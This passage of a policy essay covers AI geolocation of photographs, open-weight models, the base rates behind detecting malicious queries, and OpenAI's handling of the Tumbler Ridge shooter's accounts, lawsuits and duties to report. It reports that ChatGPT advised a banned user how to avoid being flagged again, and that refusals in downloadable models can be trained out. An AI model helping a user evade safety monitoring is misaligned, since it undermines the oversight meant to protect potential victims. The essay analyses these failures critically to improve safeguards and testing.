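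Wang and colleagues tested the method on five commercial systems, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They report that fewer than 5% of guesses fell within 1 km of the true location and that predictions landed more than 2,500 km away. The 5% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the four models in the GeoShield test placed only 4.9% to 9.1% of unaltered street views within 1 km. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different models. The 2,500 km figure is better evidence, but if it is an average, a few guesses on the wrong continent could account for much of it.

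Slight changes to a photograph do less to hide the country. To hide it, Wang and colleagues offer an option that replaces visible clues with invented ones. This cut the share of correct guesses to 0% for the region and 20% for the country. A dissident might accept a false background, but a journalist who needs to verify where a photograph was taken could not use the altered version.

Even a perfect alteration can't hide a caption that names the neighbourhood, or an unaltered copy that a friend has posted. Photographs also stay online for years, and the changes may not work against future models, so a woman in hiding is still safer if she doesn't post the view from her balcony.

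### Models that anyone can download

The company behind a hosted chatbot runs the model on its own computers, so it can filter answers, read flagged conversations and close accounts. When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a computer they choose, the developer doesn't see their questions and has no account to close. The model still has the refusals the developer trained into it, but anyone with the weights can train them out.

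A company that offers an open-weight model as an online service can add its own controls, but these apply only to people who use that service. A stalker can avoid them by downloading the model and running it privately.

Developers can no longer control who uses AI to identify the city and country where a photograph was taken. The two models that did so correctly for about nine in ten of McAfee's travel photographs were both free to download. Altering photographs may offer some protection, since it doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation, but a pursuer with his own copy of a model can train it on altered pictures to get around this.

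Controls on hosted models are still worth having. The people accused of the attacks in Florida and Tumbler Ridge used ChatGPT, a hosted consumer product, even though open-weight models were available.

### A million false alarms

Suppose, hypothetically, that people ask a chatbot 100 million questions about places each day, and 10 of those questions are malicious. A detector that correctly classifies 99% of harmless questions and 99% of malicious ones would catch an average of 9.9 malicious questions a day. It would also falsely flag about a million harmless ones.

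Only about one alarm in 101,000 would be real. If staff spent two minutes on each alarm, the company would need more than 4,000 people working eight hours a day to find ten dangerous questions. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only one in every 10 million harmless questions.

The calculation changes if the company considers an account's history. Suppose staff have already warned some accounts about violent content, and these accounts send one in 10,000 of the harmless questions but half of the malicious ones. The company could then review only the alarms from those accounts.

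| | All accounts | Accounts with an earlier warning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions | 99,999,990 | 10,000 |
| Malicious questions | 10 | 5 |
| False alarms | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| True alarms | 10 | 5 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 101,000 | 1 in 21 |

A few staff could read 105 conversations a day carefully, but the company would miss the five malicious questions from people with no earlier warning. The example also makes the detector look better by assuming that people with an earlier warning are no more likely to set off a false alarm, when a crime novelist, for instance, might set off both the warning and the false alarm.

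Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, also argues in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* that only patterns across several sessions can identify a credible threat. Those patterns are lost if the user can start again with a new account.

### The account that OpenAI closed

OpenAI closed Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months before she killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. Van Rootselaar, who was 18, went on to kill five children and an educator at the local secondary school, and then herself.

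In June 2025 an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026).

The standard requires a threat to be both credible and imminent, but a credible threat of an attack eight months away is not imminent in any ordinary sense. The standard will therefore tend to miss people whose plans develop slowly, and if the company closes their accounts, it can no longer monitor them as their plans become urgent.

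She already had a second account or soon opened one. Mother Jones reports that she moved to it quickly after the ban, that ChatGPT advised her there on how to avoid being flagged again, and that she kept discussing weapons and mass shootings until February 2026. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but says it discovered this account only after the police had named her. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the company has not told Mother Jones whether its systems ever flagged the second account. The answer would help show whether OpenAI needs to fix its automated detection or its review of flagged accounts.

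Nobody can say whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. The local police already knew of other worrying behaviour. In October 2026 the FBI arrested a person in Washington state for allegedly giving the shooter advice and money over the last six months. That person has pleaded not guilty. Geographic knowledge probably contributed little, since the shooter lived in the town.

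### The lawsuits and OpenAI's reply

Seven families sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in April 2026, and 30 more complaints followed on 2 September. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the plaintiffs' central allegation is that OpenAI's investigators considered the threat credible and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the public relations team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them.

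OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the decision, and denied that public relations had influenced it. The plaintiffs make this claim "on information and belief", which means they think it is true but can't yet prove it. The disagreement among staff has better support, since the Wall Street Journal reported it before most of the suits were filed.

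British Columbia's government has also sued. Its attorney general says that OpenAI refused to share the chat history, as Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports. By November there were 41 suits, and OpenAI asked a federal court in California to dismiss them all. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) summarises its arguments:

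- The American constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with a chatbot.
- OpenAI had no duty to tell the police. Californian law can require psychotherapists to protect people whom a patient threatens, but neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist.
- ChatGPT is a changing online service and not a product, so the law on defective products doesn't apply.
- Her use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three from November 2025, and none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

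The last argument is weaker than it looks, because someone can plan an attack on a school without typing its name. According to Mother Jones, she discussed schools and shopping centres as possible targets with ChatGPT. Outsiders can't check either account against the full record, which OpenAI wants the court to keep sealed because of the police investigation. The province and the school district have proposed blacking out only the sensitive parts. On 17 December 2026, the judge is due to hear a request to open the records and OpenAI's request to have the case tried in British Columbia.

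OpenAI has accepted some responsibility outside court. Altman said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. O'Leary's letter says that OpenAI now consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases, and no longer expects a user to have named a target, a method and a time before it reports an account. The letter also promises a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. OpenAI says that under the new rules it would report the account it banned in June 2025.

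This admission means that OpenAI had enough information to report the user at the time, and that its criteria kept it from doing so. However, the company wrote the letter after the shooting, when it knew which banned user had become a killer. Its claim would be easier to judge if the company said how many other accounts it would have reported to the police under the new rules.

### Whether to tell the police

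A chatbot company may be the only organisation to have read what a future attacker is planning. If its trained reviewers think a user may be about to kill someone, failing to report it is hard to justify. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that Tumbler Ridge shows the danger of letting companies decide whether to make such reports.

Monitoring also affects the privacy of users who pose no threat. TechCentral.ie cites the civil rights lawyer Jenin Younes, who warns that compulsory monitoring of private chats could infringe constitutional rights. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, adds that monitoring tools may flag minority groups more often, and that AI companies lack a therapist's training and professional accountability. People who expect a chatbot to report them may also stop confiding in it, including some whom it would have persuaded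 to get help.

A mistaken report can also do serious harm. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer whom the authorities held for 54 days after OpenAI passed on conversations in which he allegedly discussed killing his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer says that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI cites the arrest as a sign that its reports disrupt violent plans. The arrest may well have protected a child, but it doesn't prove that the threat was real, and messages without the replies are poor evidence of what someone meant.

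The objection to compulsory monitoring is stronger than the objection to reporting. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had already monitored the account and its staff had read the messages, so most of the loss of privacy had happened. The remaining risk was that police would be sent to a harmless person. A narrow duty would limit that risk by requiring a company to report threats that its trained reviewers judge credible and to hand over both sides of the conversation. The duty should not depend on imminence alone. A company might review less so that it had less to report, and a law would have to guard against that.

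The base rates also support a narrow duty to report. Nearly everyone who asks when a building is busy is harmless, so one such question should never lead to a report. OpenAI made roughly 200 reports in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day, so it evidently doesn't report every alarm. Rijo points out that the company didn't say how many led to arrests or how the total compares with earlier quarters. The total alone doesn't show whether OpenAI reports too little or too much.

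### The criminal investigation in Florida

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and, separately, opened a criminal investigation into it. The lawsuit, filed in June 2026, also names Altman and alleges that he and the company marketed ChatGPT as safe, including for children, and failed to warn users of its dangers. Bond describes it as the first by a state against OpenAI. The criminal investigation concerns the Florida State University shooting and was still under way in September.

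The dispute over the Tumbler Ridge shooting is mostly about what OpenAI did after its staff had seen the warning signs, while the Florida dispute is mostly about the answers ChatGPT gave, including the ordinary one about the student union. A criminal case over those answers would be difficult because prosecutors generally have to prove a guilty state of mind beyond reasonable doubt, and when software answers automatically, there may be no one at the company who knew what the user intended. Evidence that staff had read the conversations would make such a case much easier to bring, which gives companies an unfortunate reason not to read users' conversations.

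### How the law treats a location that a model has guessed

Wang and colleagues say that major privacy laws, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act, treat location data as sensitive. This is only partly true of a location that a model has inferred from a picture.

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and gives location data as an example of what can identify someone. The definition doesn't depend on how anyone obtained the information, so if a model works out where a named woman lives, her address is personal data, just as it would be if it came from her phone. Location is not one of the "special categories", such as health and religion, that receive the strongest protection, but it may fall under them if it shows that she visits a particular clinic or mosque.

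California treats location data as sensitive if it locates a person to within 564 metres, the radius Luo and colleagues borrowed for their test, and is "derived from a device". A phone's GPS reading clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a model's guess based on the roofs in a photograph does, because a device took the picture but the model inferred the location from its knowledge of roofs.

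Both laws are aimed mainly at organisations. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, and California's act applies to businesses, so stalking law is the more obvious remedy against a jealous former partner. Data protection law is more relevant to the companies that process the photographs, but even then a woman can't object to the use of her picture if she never learns that someone uploaded it.

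Regulators can also investigate how a chatbot uses what people tell it. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating whether ChatGPT used personal information appropriately in the Tumbler Ridge case, including whether its replies could influence behaviour. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has gone to court to contest an order to produce documents. The company has cited privacy as one reason for its caution about reporting to police, so its resistance to a privacy regulator is awkward, though it may have good legal objections to the order.

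### Turning incidents into tests

After an incident, a developer should first find out which safeguard failed. In the Tumbler Ridge case, at least four may have failed: the model's answers, the detection of the second account, the reviewers' judgment and the standard for telling the police. A normal test before release would only reveal problems with the model's answers.

The next model's tests should therefore cover the model, the monitoring and the reviewers together. Testers could write conversations that follow the same course as the real ones, without the names or the dangerous details, and spread them over several sessions and two accounts. They would check whether the model keeps refusing when the user repeats a request, because Mother Jones reports that ChatGPT often didn't. They would also check whether the model helps the user avoid detection, whether the monitoring connects the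 two accounts, and whether reviewers who don't know the outcome would report the user. Each conversation needs a harmless counterpart, such as one with a novelist, because otherwise the developer may fix the failure by reporting harmless users too.

The developer should withhold some of these conversations from the people who train the model, so that the model can't pass by learning one famous case.

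Incidents should also change the threat model. If attackers turn out to use chatbots mostly for encouragement, the tests should give that more weight. If several stalkers have used a model to locate people from photographs, the developer has a reason to make the model's answers about location less precise, or to set a lower threshold like the one Google DeepMind uses for harms short of catastrophe.

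The developer will seldom learn of stalking cases unless it looks for them, and random checks would find few. If staff read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations that the detector had passed as harmless and found nothing wrong, a standard rule of thumb would let them be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3 in 10,000. With 100 million questions a day, that would still allow for 30,000 malicious ones, while the invented example had only ten. Domestic violence charities and the police are more likely to hear from victims, so the developer should give them a simple way to report cases and tell them what it changed as a result.

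OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, with anonymised examples of harm and data on how well its safeguards work. It has not committed to publishing particular figures. The most useful figures for outside testers would be how many banned users came back, how long OpenAI took to find them, and how many of the people it reported turned out to be harmless.
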